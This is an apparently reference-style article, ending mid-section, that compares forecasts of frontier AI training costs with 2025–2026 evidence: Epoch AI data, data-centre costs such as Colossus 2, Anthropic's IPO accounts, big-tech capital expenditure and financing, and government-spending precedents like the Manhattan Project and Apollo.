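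| Scharre, 2024, tapered growth | Final run | $50 million in 2022 | 2.4 times, slowing every year | Tens of billions in the mid to late 2030s | 2034 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Whole cluster | $500 million in 2022 | About 2.6 times | Over $1 trillion around 2030 | 2026 |

The forecast dates differ mostly because the forecasters assumed different growth rates. The cost of a single run passes $20 billion by 2023 in forecasts based on the 3.4-month trend, in 2029 or 2030 in those where costs keep growing two- to threefold a year, and between 2033 and 2037 in those where growth slows. The agreement on 2029 and 2030 is partly luck, because Cottier and Heim started from costs that were too low but assumed faster growth than Scharre did.

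Most of the remaining difference comes from how the forecasts measure cost. Aschenbrenner counts the cost of the whole cluster, so his projection passes $20 billion about three years before Scharre's constant-growth projection.

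## What do frontier training runs cost now, and how fast is the cost rising?

The most careful measurement of training costs covers models released up to the end of 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading developers do not publish what their newest models cost to train, so any figure for 2026 is an inference from what outsiders can still see, mainly the size of data centres and the accounts of companies. The three measures of cost have changed roughly as follows:

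| Measure | In 2022–23 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run, amortized | $40 million (GPT-4) | Undisclosed, probably several hundred million to about $2 billion |
| Largest cluster, full price | $800 million (GPT-4, without buildings) | $30 billion to $36 billion (Colossus 2) |
| Annual compute budget | $433 million (Anthropic, 2023) | About $30 billion (Anthropic), about $50 billion (OpenAI) |

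### The measured trend to 2023

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers notable models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. It counts 45 such models, or 41 in the revised version. To price the hardware, Cottier and colleagues collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip.

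For each model, they estimated how many hours of chip time the final training run took and how much value the hardware lost in those hours. They counted depreciation from the day the chip became available. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million new, but Nvidia had been selling that type of chip for about two years when training began, so at their depreciation rate the hardware was worth only a little over half as much. Over a three-month run it would have lost another 8% of its remaining value, or about $34 million. Electricity brings the total close to their published figure of $40 million.

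Across all 41 models, the cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. Cottier and colleagues first reported a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1 for this growth rate, then a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9 in a later version of the study. The later interval is narrower because its confidence level is lower. Converting the earlier one to 90% gives almost exactly the same range, so the uncertainty is practically unchanged.

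The assumed cost of Google's chips has more effect on the result. Google trains its models on its own processors, called TPUs, which it rents out but does not sell, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a fourth-generation TPU cost about $2,200 to make and that an equivalent Nvidia chip would have sold for about $12,100. They used a value in between, about $5,200. When they left out the models with estimated TPU costs, their growth estimate rose to 3.0 times a year (interval 2.4 to 3.7), although only 22 models remained. Using cloud rental prices instead gave 2.5 times a year.

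On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting them 17% and electricity 9%. For four models, the cost of the whole development, including experiments and staff, was 47% to 64% computing hardware and only 2% to 6% energy, with nearly all of the rest going to pay. The cost of training depends mostly on the number and price of chips. Electricity has little direct effect on it, though it may be hard to obtain.

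If training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 each year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues therefore projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, possibly sooner.

### A faster estimate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, gives a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year. It doesn't include a margin of error or a starting year for that rate. It also reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the reported rate. Scharre used the same calculation, but with slower growth in computation.

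If the cost starts from the same $40 million but grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, it reaches about $4.7 billion at the start of 2027, more than four times the result at the slower rate.

However, Cottier and colleagues included frontier models of every kind since 2016, while the fivefold growth in computation is for the top five language models since 2020. The average for the top five can rise faster than the cost of the single most expensive model. GPT-4 used far more computation than its competitors when it appeared, and as other developers caught up, the average rose even when nobody trained anything larger.

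The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier. Training compute therefore grew just under fourfold a year between the two models. After allowing for better chips, the cost grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which is between the two published rates and closer to the slower one. Two models make a weak trend, but they are a better guide to the cost of the most expensive run than an average over five models.

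Other writers have mixed different growth figures together. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the growth in the cost of leading models at 2 to 3.5 times a year, but cites only Cottier and colleagues for that range. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a doubling time of eight months in a heading, but its text gives growth of 2.4 times a year, which is a doubling every nine and a half months.

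### The runs of 2025 and 2026

Grok 4's training run would have cost about $440 million in 2022 dollars at the price of computation Scharre projected for 2025. That agrees with Epoch AI's statement in September 2025 that the most advanced models have an amortized cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI considers its most reliable estimates of computation accurate to within a factor of three, and its least reliable to within a factor of thirty. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is among the most reliable, the run could have cost anything from $150 million to $1.3 billion.

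There is less evidence on the cost of the leading models of 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to its *Our latest work*. Neither company has disclosed how much computation its model took or what the run cost.

The most expensive model is also no longer necessarily the most capable. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern. A run of that size would have cost around $900 million at 2025 prices.

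*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes the reduction to OpenAI using a smaller model and concentrating on post-training. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, has traditionally taken most of the computation. In post-training, developers refine the model's behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as mathematical or programming problems, and the training process adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt costs less with a smaller model, so the same money pays for more of them.

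GPT-4.5 had shown the weakness of relying on size. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he thought OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Cost probably doesn't explain the choice, because a $900 million run would have been a small part of OpenAI's spending on computing by then. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computation again, but OpenAI has not published the figure needed to confirm this.

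Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to define a final run. A developer can pretrain a model once, then release a new version after each of several rounds of post-training. Charging the whole cost of pretraining to every release counts it several times, while charging it only to the first makes the later versions look very cheap. Counting FLOP also has a drawback, because the same number of operations can cost more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts, and they usually complete fewer operations per second at this than in pretraining.

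The experiments behind a model cost more than its final training run. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million, more than twice the cost of its final run. According to Epoch AI, by 2024 OpenAI was using more computing for experiments than for final runs and serving users combined. A developer could double its research spending without enlarging its largest run, and a forecast based on final runs would miss the increase.

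### What the largest clusters cost

Clusters are easier to observe than training runs, because large data centres show up in satellite images and building permits. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023. It estimates that all of OpenAI's data centres together had the capacity of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

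Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the power capacity of Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. At this rate, the site would cost about $36 billion to build if all of that power goes to computing equipment. If the figure includes cooling and other overheads, which add about 14% in Epoch AI's model, the cost is closer to $32 billion. Epoch AI also estimates capital costs of $35 billion for a 1.1-gigawatt data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana. At the same cost per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would cost about $30 billion.

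These are estimates for typical sites, and SpaceXAI's bill may differ. Epoch AI assumes current Nvidia servers and electricity from the public grid. A company that builds its own power plant would probably pay more.

The price of a cluster also gives an upper estimate for the cost of a training run. Epoch AI converts the upfront cost into a yearly one by multiplying the price of the servers by 0.24 and the price of the buildings by 0.13. These factors spread the purchase over the years of use and add a return on the money invested. With running costs included, a one-gigawatt cluster costs $8.5 billion a year. That could be $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years, or $7 billion if it lasted seven.

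At $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, three months on the whole of Colossus 2 would cost about $2 billion. If each H100-equivalent had a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of it, the run would use 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than nine times the training compute of Grok 4. The $2 billion includes buildings and the cost of capital, which Cottier and colleagues leave out of their estimates. A run could cost more if it lasted longer or used several sites. But developers need the same machines for experiments and customers, and there is no public evidence that anyone has devoted a whole site of this size to one run.

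Spending on the largest clusters shows no sign of slowing. According to Epoch AI's *Ben Cottier* page, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months. If the cost per megawatt stays about the same, the cost of the largest site is growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase cost of training hardware grew by a factor of 2.5 a year up to 2023. Aschenbrenner projected a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars in 2026, and so far he has been right.

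### What developers spend in a year

The best evidence on annual budgets comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to $7.33 billion in 2025. Epoch AI finds that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Together with $8.95 billion for the first half, that makes almost $19 billion in nine months. If the last quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will spend about $29 billion in 2026, roughly four times as much as in 2025.

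The accounts also show roughly where the money goes. The table gives the figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the last two rows itself.

| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
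| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Training and research grew from about half of the total to two thirds, even though the number of paying customers was rising quickly. The split is approximate because Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of machines and, as Tom's Hardware notes, does not disclose how it divides the cost. The last row also includes the computing Anthropic's staff use when working with Claude, and it doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

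If two thirds of the budget still went to these purposes in the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on them at a rate of about $26 billion a year. The total for 2026 would be around $19 billion. This part of the budget best matches Scharre's corporate limit of $20 billion, so Anthropic has already come close to that limit, ten years before his tapered curve brings a single run to $30 billion. Since Anthropic can evidently pay this much, whether $20 billion is still the right limit depends on how much companies can now raise.

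OpenAI spends more, but outsiders know less about where the money goes. Epoch AI reports a computing budget of roughly $50 billion for OpenAI in 2026. If that fits the threefold yearly growth Epoch has found, OpenAI spent around $17 billion on computing in 2025. Accounts made public by the writer Ed Zitron point to a similar amount. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, although some of those payments may not have been for computing. No published figures divide the 2026 budget between research and serving users, but OpenAI has so many users that Anthropic's two-thirds share for research may be too high for it.

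The budgets offer another rough check on the cost of a run. If final runs took a tenth of Anthropic's research and training budget, the estimated share at OpenAI in 2024, they would cost about $1.9 billion in total in 2026. Anthropic released several models that year, so its most expensive run probably cost less than that. Anthropic's actual share may also differ from OpenAI's, and a share of 5% or 20% would halve or double the total.

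### Where 2026 falls on Scharre's curves

Scharre's two projections are still close together in 2025 and 2026. The table gives the size of the run, calculated from his inputs, and its cost in 2022 dollars. The cost would be somewhat higher at today's prices.

| | Constant growth | Tapered growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of final run, 2025 | $650 million | $415 million |
| Computation, 2025 | 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
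| Cost of final run, 2026 | $1.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Computation, 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is almost exactly on the tapered curve for 2025. This supports the taper only weakly, because the curves differ by a factor of just 1.6 that year and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. Another developer may also have trained a larger model without disclosing it.

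The available evidence for 2026 fits both curves. The constant-growth curve puts the largest run at $1.5 billion, which would need about half of Colossus 2 for three months. The tapered curve puts it at $0.7 billion, which would need about a quarter. Either run would have been feasible, and either would fit within the estimate from Anthropic's budget of up to $1.9 billion for all its final runs in the year. Cottier and colleagues' trend gives a little over $1 billion by the end of the year, about halfway between the two curves. Only the 3.5-fold rate, which gives $4.7 billion, is clearly above both, and no known run has come near that amount.

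In Scharre's tapered projection, the doubling time for cost lengthens from about 13 months in 2024 to nearly 16 months in 2026. The largest sites have instead kept doubling in power every ten months. At that rate, their power grows 5.3-fold over the two years from mid-2024, while cost would rise 5.6-fold under constant growth and threefold under the taper. Annual compute budgets have grown even faster, by a factor of three to four each year.

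Developers' total spending on computing does not show the slowdown that Scharre assumed. Growth in the cost of final runs may still be slowing, if developers are putting a larger share of their money into experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users. GPT-5's final run, for example, shrank while the budget grew. If this shift is slowing growth, Scharre's curve for a single run could turn out about right, but not for the reason he gave, which was that costs were approaching what companies can afford.

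Better data on individual runs could show within a few years whether cost growth is constant or tapering. The two curves differ by a factor of three in 2027 and four and a half in 2028, when a run would cost $8.6 billion under constant growth and $1.9 billion under the taper. By then, even an estimate accurate to within a factor of three could rule out one of them, provided that outsiders can still estimate the computation used to train the largest model.

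## How much can a large corporation spend on training?

Scharre based his corporate limit of tens of billions of dollars a year on what a few large companies were spending in 2022. That year, capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as factories, data centres and chips) was $36 billion at the chipmaker TSMC, $32 billion at Meta and $59 billion at Amazon. The 2023 estimates he cited were lower for all three. He also noted that Meta spent $36 billion between 2019 and 2022 on the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds, with no guarantee of earning the money back.

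Some of these examples are better evidence than others. TSMC mostly builds factories for customers it already has, and Amazon's figure includes its warehouses and delivery network. Meta's metaverse research is closer to a very large training run because Meta could not know whether it would pay off, but the company spent an average of only $9 billion a year on it. Scharre's specific limit of $20 billion is more than twice that, and about a third of Amazon's capital expenditure in 2022. Carey had assumed the same limit six years earlier, in 2018, when the companies were smaller.

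### Capital expenditure since 2022

Spending has risen steeply since then. D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026) puts Amazon's capital expenditure at $128 billion in 2025 and about $220 billion in 2026, 3.7 times the 2022 figure. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, more than four times as much as in 2022. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Microsoft recently lowered its plan for the financial year ending in June 2027 from $175 billion to $170 billion, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

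These plans total $720 billion to $740 billion. The total has changed little since April, when Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) put it at up to $725 billion. The same four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal count in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026), so the April plans implied a one-year increase of 77%. Over the four years since 2022, Amazon's capital expenditure has grown by an average of 39% a year and Meta's by about 45%.

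The companies expect to spend more in 2027 than in 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that capital expenditure would be "meaningfully more", and Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, announced a significant increase. Neither gave a figure. *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Alphabet will spend more than $300 billion in 2027, but the remarks it quotes from Ashkenazi don't include that number. Bank of America forecasts that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be about 60% more than in 2026 if the forecast covers the same four companies, and a smaller increase if it also includes others, such as Oracle.

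### Why capital expenditure is not a training budget

Much of what Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet buy serves customers who rent computing power from them. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. Meta has no cloud business, but it needs chips to select advertisements and run its apps as well as to train models.

The equipment also lasts several years, so only part of its cost counts toward the year of purchase. About 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes to shorter-lived assets, mainly processors, up from 50% a year earlier. The rest goes to longer-lived assets, such as buildings.

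Companies do not usually say how much of their capital expenditure supports training, so any estimate has to assume a share. Suppose a company spends $200 billion in a year, roughly Alphabet's plan, and puts all of it into data centres. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, it gets 5.3 gigawatts of computing equipment. At $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the equipment provides computing worth about $45 billion a year.

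The amount available for one final training run then depends on how much of this computing goes to research and training, and how much of that share the run takes:

| How the company uses its new equipment | Share for research and training | Share of that for one run | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for customers | 25% | 10% | $1.1 billion |
| Half for research and training | 50% | 25% | $5.6 billion |
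| Entirely for research and training | 100% | 80% | $36 billion |

The shares in the second column are this reference's assumptions, and those in the third come from earlier estimates. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for final runs in 2024, while Cottier and colleagues' estimates for developing a single model imply a share of between 25% and about 80%. The first row is close to what the largest runs probably cost in 2026. In the last row, the company would have to give its customers none of its new computing power, and any cloud provider that did this would lose much of its business.

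Equipment from earlier years would add to each of these figures. Even so, a company with $200 billion of capital expenditure is far from able to train a $200 billion model. Using only one year's purchases, it would have to devote about 44% of its new computing to a $20 billion run.

Scharre compared the amortized cost of a run with the full price of a year's purchases. In this example, the full price is more than four times the yearly cost of the computing it buys. The gap would narrow if the company kept spending $200 billion every year, because it would be using equipment from several years at once. As long as spending keeps growing at its current rate, a limit taken directly from capital expenditure will be too high.

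### How companies pay

Companies have paid for most of this equipment with the cash their businesses generate, but by autumn 2026 that cash no longer covered the cost at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. The table shows free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure. Amazon's capital expenditure is calculated from the other two figures.

| Company | Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
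|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Amazon's figures come from IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), and Meta's from TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026). Amazon also had negative free cash flow of $23.5 billion in the year to June 2022. Alphabet reported its first negative quarter in the summer of 2026, after 22 years on the stock market, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). A single $5.2 billion payment for a European Commission fine equalled more than half of its shortfall in the latest quarter. Microsoft still had positive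 free cash flow of $18.6 billion, 27% less than a year earlier, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

Companies have covered the difference partly by borrowing. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. LaC News24 also reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts debt will grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

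They are also selling shares. Between July and September, Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from shares and $28.7 billion from bonds, together more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter. It ended September with $265.1 billion in cash and securities it could sell. Meta began a sale of about $35 billion in ordinary and convertible preferred shares in October and plans to sell up to $60 billion more from early 2027, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), which cites Reuters.

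Leasing lets a company use computing equipment without paying the full price upfront. Microsoft has signed a contract worth nearly $20 billion to rent AI computing capacity from Nebius into the 2030s. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, has arranged a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers. That is more than the estimated cost of Colossus 2. Such deals can draw on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the bond market.

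Leasing shifts much of the risk to the companies that own the equipment. Nebius and similar firms have less money of their own than Microsoft and depend heavily on loans. 聯合新聞網 reports that investors worry that higher interest rates will make this borrowing too expensive, or that lenders will withdraw.

Some of the money comes from the companies that sell the chips. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have said they would buy up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, which would give Meta money it can use to buy their products. Amazon and Google likewise invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. These arrangements let a developer spend more, but if the developer fails, the supplier loses as both an investor and a seller.

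A year's capital expenditure does not include long-term commitments. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of them, some for years after 2031. Portfolio puts Meta's at about $825 billion, mostly for data centres, AI equipment and cloud computing. The companies will owe most of this money whether or not their AI products succeed, which leaves them less free to increase training budgets later.

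### What AI developers earn

In 2022, a company that wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars on training would have had to take the money from another of its businesses, such as advertising or online retail. Anthropic can now pay for much of its computing with what customers spend on its Claude models. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Half-year figures in a share prospectus are normally unaudited.

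Anthropic's spending on computing fell from twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of its revenue a year later. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion was mainly an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's rising value made the notes that investors can exchange for its shares more valuable.

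One good quarter is weak evidence that Anthropic can keep paying for its own growth. Epoch AI estimates the company's third-quarter computing costs at nearly $10 billion, more than it spent in the whole first half. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that revenue growth slowed in the third quarter.

Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, more than six times Scharre's limit of $20 billion. Its planned share sale could raise as much as $100 billion more. But Mowshowitz also estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, compares the company's growth with a figure of $441 billion, which appears to be a narrower count of its commitments. If the commitments total $800 billion, Anthropic's cash would cover about a sixth of them, and the rest would have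 to come from future revenue or new investors.

OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027, so it has no comparable prospectus. Estimates of its revenue depend on company statements and press reports, some citing unnamed sources, and are less reliable than the figures in Anthropic's filing.

### Will revenue cover the cost?

Scharre acknowledged that AI revenue could raise the corporate limit, but he left this out of his projections. Anthropic's accounts are now the best evidence that it could, because the company has few sources of income besides selling access to its own models. The number of organisations that pay Anthropic $100,000 or more annually has risen to almost 12,000, from under 1,000 twelve months before.

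Cloud revenue is growing quickly too. In the third quarter of 2026, it rose by 39% at Amazon Web Services, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion. Jassy expects Amazon's cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). Two years of 40% growth would take it from its current rate of $184 billion a year to about $360 billion.

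Some of this revenue comes from AI developers, who pay partly with investors' money. If Anthropic and OpenAI had bought all their computing from these three clouds, they would have provided about a fifth of the clouds' combined third-quarter revenue of $110 billion and around two fifths of its growth from a year earlier. This calculation uses Epoch AI's estimates and spreads OpenAI's $50 billion evenly over 2026. Both developers also use other suppliers, so their real share is smaller. Most of the clouds' revenue therefore comes from other customers, but the clouds' growth would slow noticeably if investors stopped funding the developers.

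Cloud revenue is also weak evidence of whether training is profitable. A customer may rent chips to run an old model or for work unrelated to AI. A company could earn a good return on its data centres and still decide that a $20 billion training run was a poor investment.

Investors who doubt the returns can point to Bank of America's forecast that the largest data centre operators will spend $163 billion more in 2027 than their businesses generate in cash. The rating agency Moody's warned in July that investment plans could "threaten credit quality" at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports Moody's estimate that these six companies owe about $460 billion in direct debt.

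Oracle has come under the most pressure. In June, another agency, S&P Global, lowered Oracle's rating to one step above junk, the grades considered risky. Many funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds, so a further downgrade would probably make borrowing harder and more expensive. Moody's did not see the same danger at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, whose finances it considered very strong.

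Shareholders have also become more cautious. Alphabet's shares fell by 12% the day after its October results, its largest one-day fall ever. AI spending was not the only reason, since the results also included disappointing advertising revenue and a lower profit. The shares had also fallen by more than 7% in July, when Alphabet reported a record quarterly profit but raised its spending plan by $15 billion. Within a week in October, some investors lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

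Investors have reacted worst to spending by companies without obvious AI revenue. In April, Meta and Alphabet both raised their spending plans, but Alphabet's shares rose while Meta's fell. City AM's *Big Tech results* attributes the difference to Google Cloud's growing profits, since Meta has no cloud business to demonstrate a return on its investment. Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, fell from 40% to 20% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Meta (2026). A legal charge of $9.9 billion accounts for about three quarters of that fall.

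So far, these doubts have made financing more expensive but have not stopped the spending. Amazon and Alphabet have kept their plans for 2026 and expect to spend more in 2027. Microsoft invested less than expected in the latest quarter because suppliers delivered computing capacity late, but it says its overall plans have not changed. Bank of America's figures imply that the operators would generate about $1 trillion of cash in 2027, enough to pay for 86% of their investment. Companies with good credit ratings can probably borrow the remaining 14%.

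But the 14% depends on revenue continuing to grow. If the operators generated 20% less cash than Bank of America expects and still spent as planned, the gap would grow from $163 billion to about $363 billion. They could cut new orders, but not payments they have already promised. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* describes a similar risk over a longer period, forecasting that funding will run short around 2029 without a transformative commercial success.

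### The corporate limit in 2026

A limit of $20 billion a year is now too low. In the third quarter, Anthropic was probably spending at a rate of about $26 billion a year on training, research and its own use of Claude. If OpenAI uses half of its $50 billion computing budget for research and training, it spends a similar amount. Both companies have access to more money, so the limit for 2026 is unlikely to be below $30 billion.

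Scharre's own reasoning gives a higher figure. His $20 billion was about 34% of Amazon's capital expenditure in 2022 and 63% of Meta's. The same shares of their planned capital expenditure for 2026 would be $75 billion at Amazon and $88 billion at Meta. The companies could plausibly finance these sums, but they might not be able to turn them into computing power within a year. At Epoch AI's rates, $88 billion a year pays for more than ten gigawatts, about twice what a company could build with $200 billion.

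A reasonable estimate of the corporate limit in 2026 is therefore $30 billion to $90 billion a year, or $50 billion as a single figure. This limit covers all the computing a company uses for research and training. A final training run that took a tenth to a quarter of a $50 billion budget would cost $5 billion to $12.5 billion. Alphabet could spend more than $90 billion in a single year by drawing on its reserves of $265 billion, but it could not do so every year without much higher revenue.

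These figures are in current dollars and Scharre's are in 2022 dollars, so the increase looks slightly larger than it was. If the limit rose from $20 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2026, it grew by about 26% a year and doubled roughly every three years. The ends of the range imply growth of 11% and 46% a year. The 77% rise in capital expenditure planned for 2026 is a poor guide to how fast the limit will grow, because Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than their operations generate. To raise spending that quickly again, they would need much higher revenue or far more money from investors.

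## How much could governments spend, and would they take over?

The government range starts where corporate budgets end, so it has moved up as those budgets have grown. Its upper limit depends on how much large states would be willing to pay. Forecasters usually estimate this from earlier projects such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, whose costs look modest or enormous depending on the method used to convert them into today's money.

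### What earlier projects cost

Scharre converts the costs of past US government programmes to 2022 prices. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, cost more than $30 billion (nearly $2 billion at the time). The B-29 bomber cost about $45 billion ($3 billion at the time), more than any other US military programme of the Second World War. Both figures are totals over several years. The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon, cost $25 billion a year at its peak in the mid-1960s (nearly $3 billion a year at the time).

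In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4% of US GDP, which would now be about $122 billion a year. At the peak of Apollo, NASA received about 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year today.

The gap comes mainly from economic growth. US GDP was about $220 billion in 1944, so 0.4% of it was roughly $0.9 billion, nearly half the Manhattan Project's total cost. That is about $13 billion in 2022 prices. But the US economy is now around nine times larger than it was then, after adjusting for inflation, so the same share is $122 billion.

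The two Apollo figures also differ in scope, because the share covers Apollo alone, while $244 billion is the equivalent of NASA's whole budget. Apollo's $3 billion was a little under 0.4% of a GDP of about $800 billion. The same share of GDP today would be roughly $110 billion a year, close to the figure for the Manhattan Project. The Apollo share in the table is this reference's own calculation.

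| Project | Cost in 2022 prices | Peak share of US GDP | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Over $30 billion in total | 0.4% | $122 billion a year |
| B-29 bomber | About $45 billion in total | | |
| Apollo | $25 billion in the peak year | Just under 0.4% | About $110 billion a year |
| All of NASA | | 0.8% | $244 billion a year |

A project's inflation-adjusted cost shows roughly how much labour and material it used. Its share of GDP shows how much of the country's income it took, which is a better guide to what a government could raise now. Earlier forecasters' figures look too high next to Berg and Ho's. Carey put the Manhattan Project's peak at about 1% of GDP, and Lohn and Musser used $450 billion for a year of Apollo, nearly 2% of GDP when they wrote.

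Wars and emergencies have cost far more than any technology project. Scharre puts the US Defense Department's peacetime budget at over $800 billion a year. Defence spending was more than 12% of US GDP in the early 1950s and 36% during the Second World War. The United States also spent about $4.6 trillion responding to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Scharre concludes that the largest governments could spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on training, and in an extreme case a trillion.

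The nuclear arms race is a closer precedent than the pandemic, because it was a long effort to build advanced technology. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, an average of nearly $100 billion a year. Pandemic relief was mostly payments to households, businesses and local governments, which a government can make as soon as it has borrowed the money. A training project needs chips and power stations, whose supply cannot grow nearly as fast.

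### Is there still a separate government range?

The corporate and government ranges overlapped even in Scharre's original figures. Apollo's $25 billion a year was only slightly above the $20 billion he thought a company could spend. Amazon now plans capital expenditure of about 0.7% of US GDP for 2026, almost twice Apollo's share and close to the peak share for all of NASA. Together, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest about 2.4% of GDP, three times NASA's peak.

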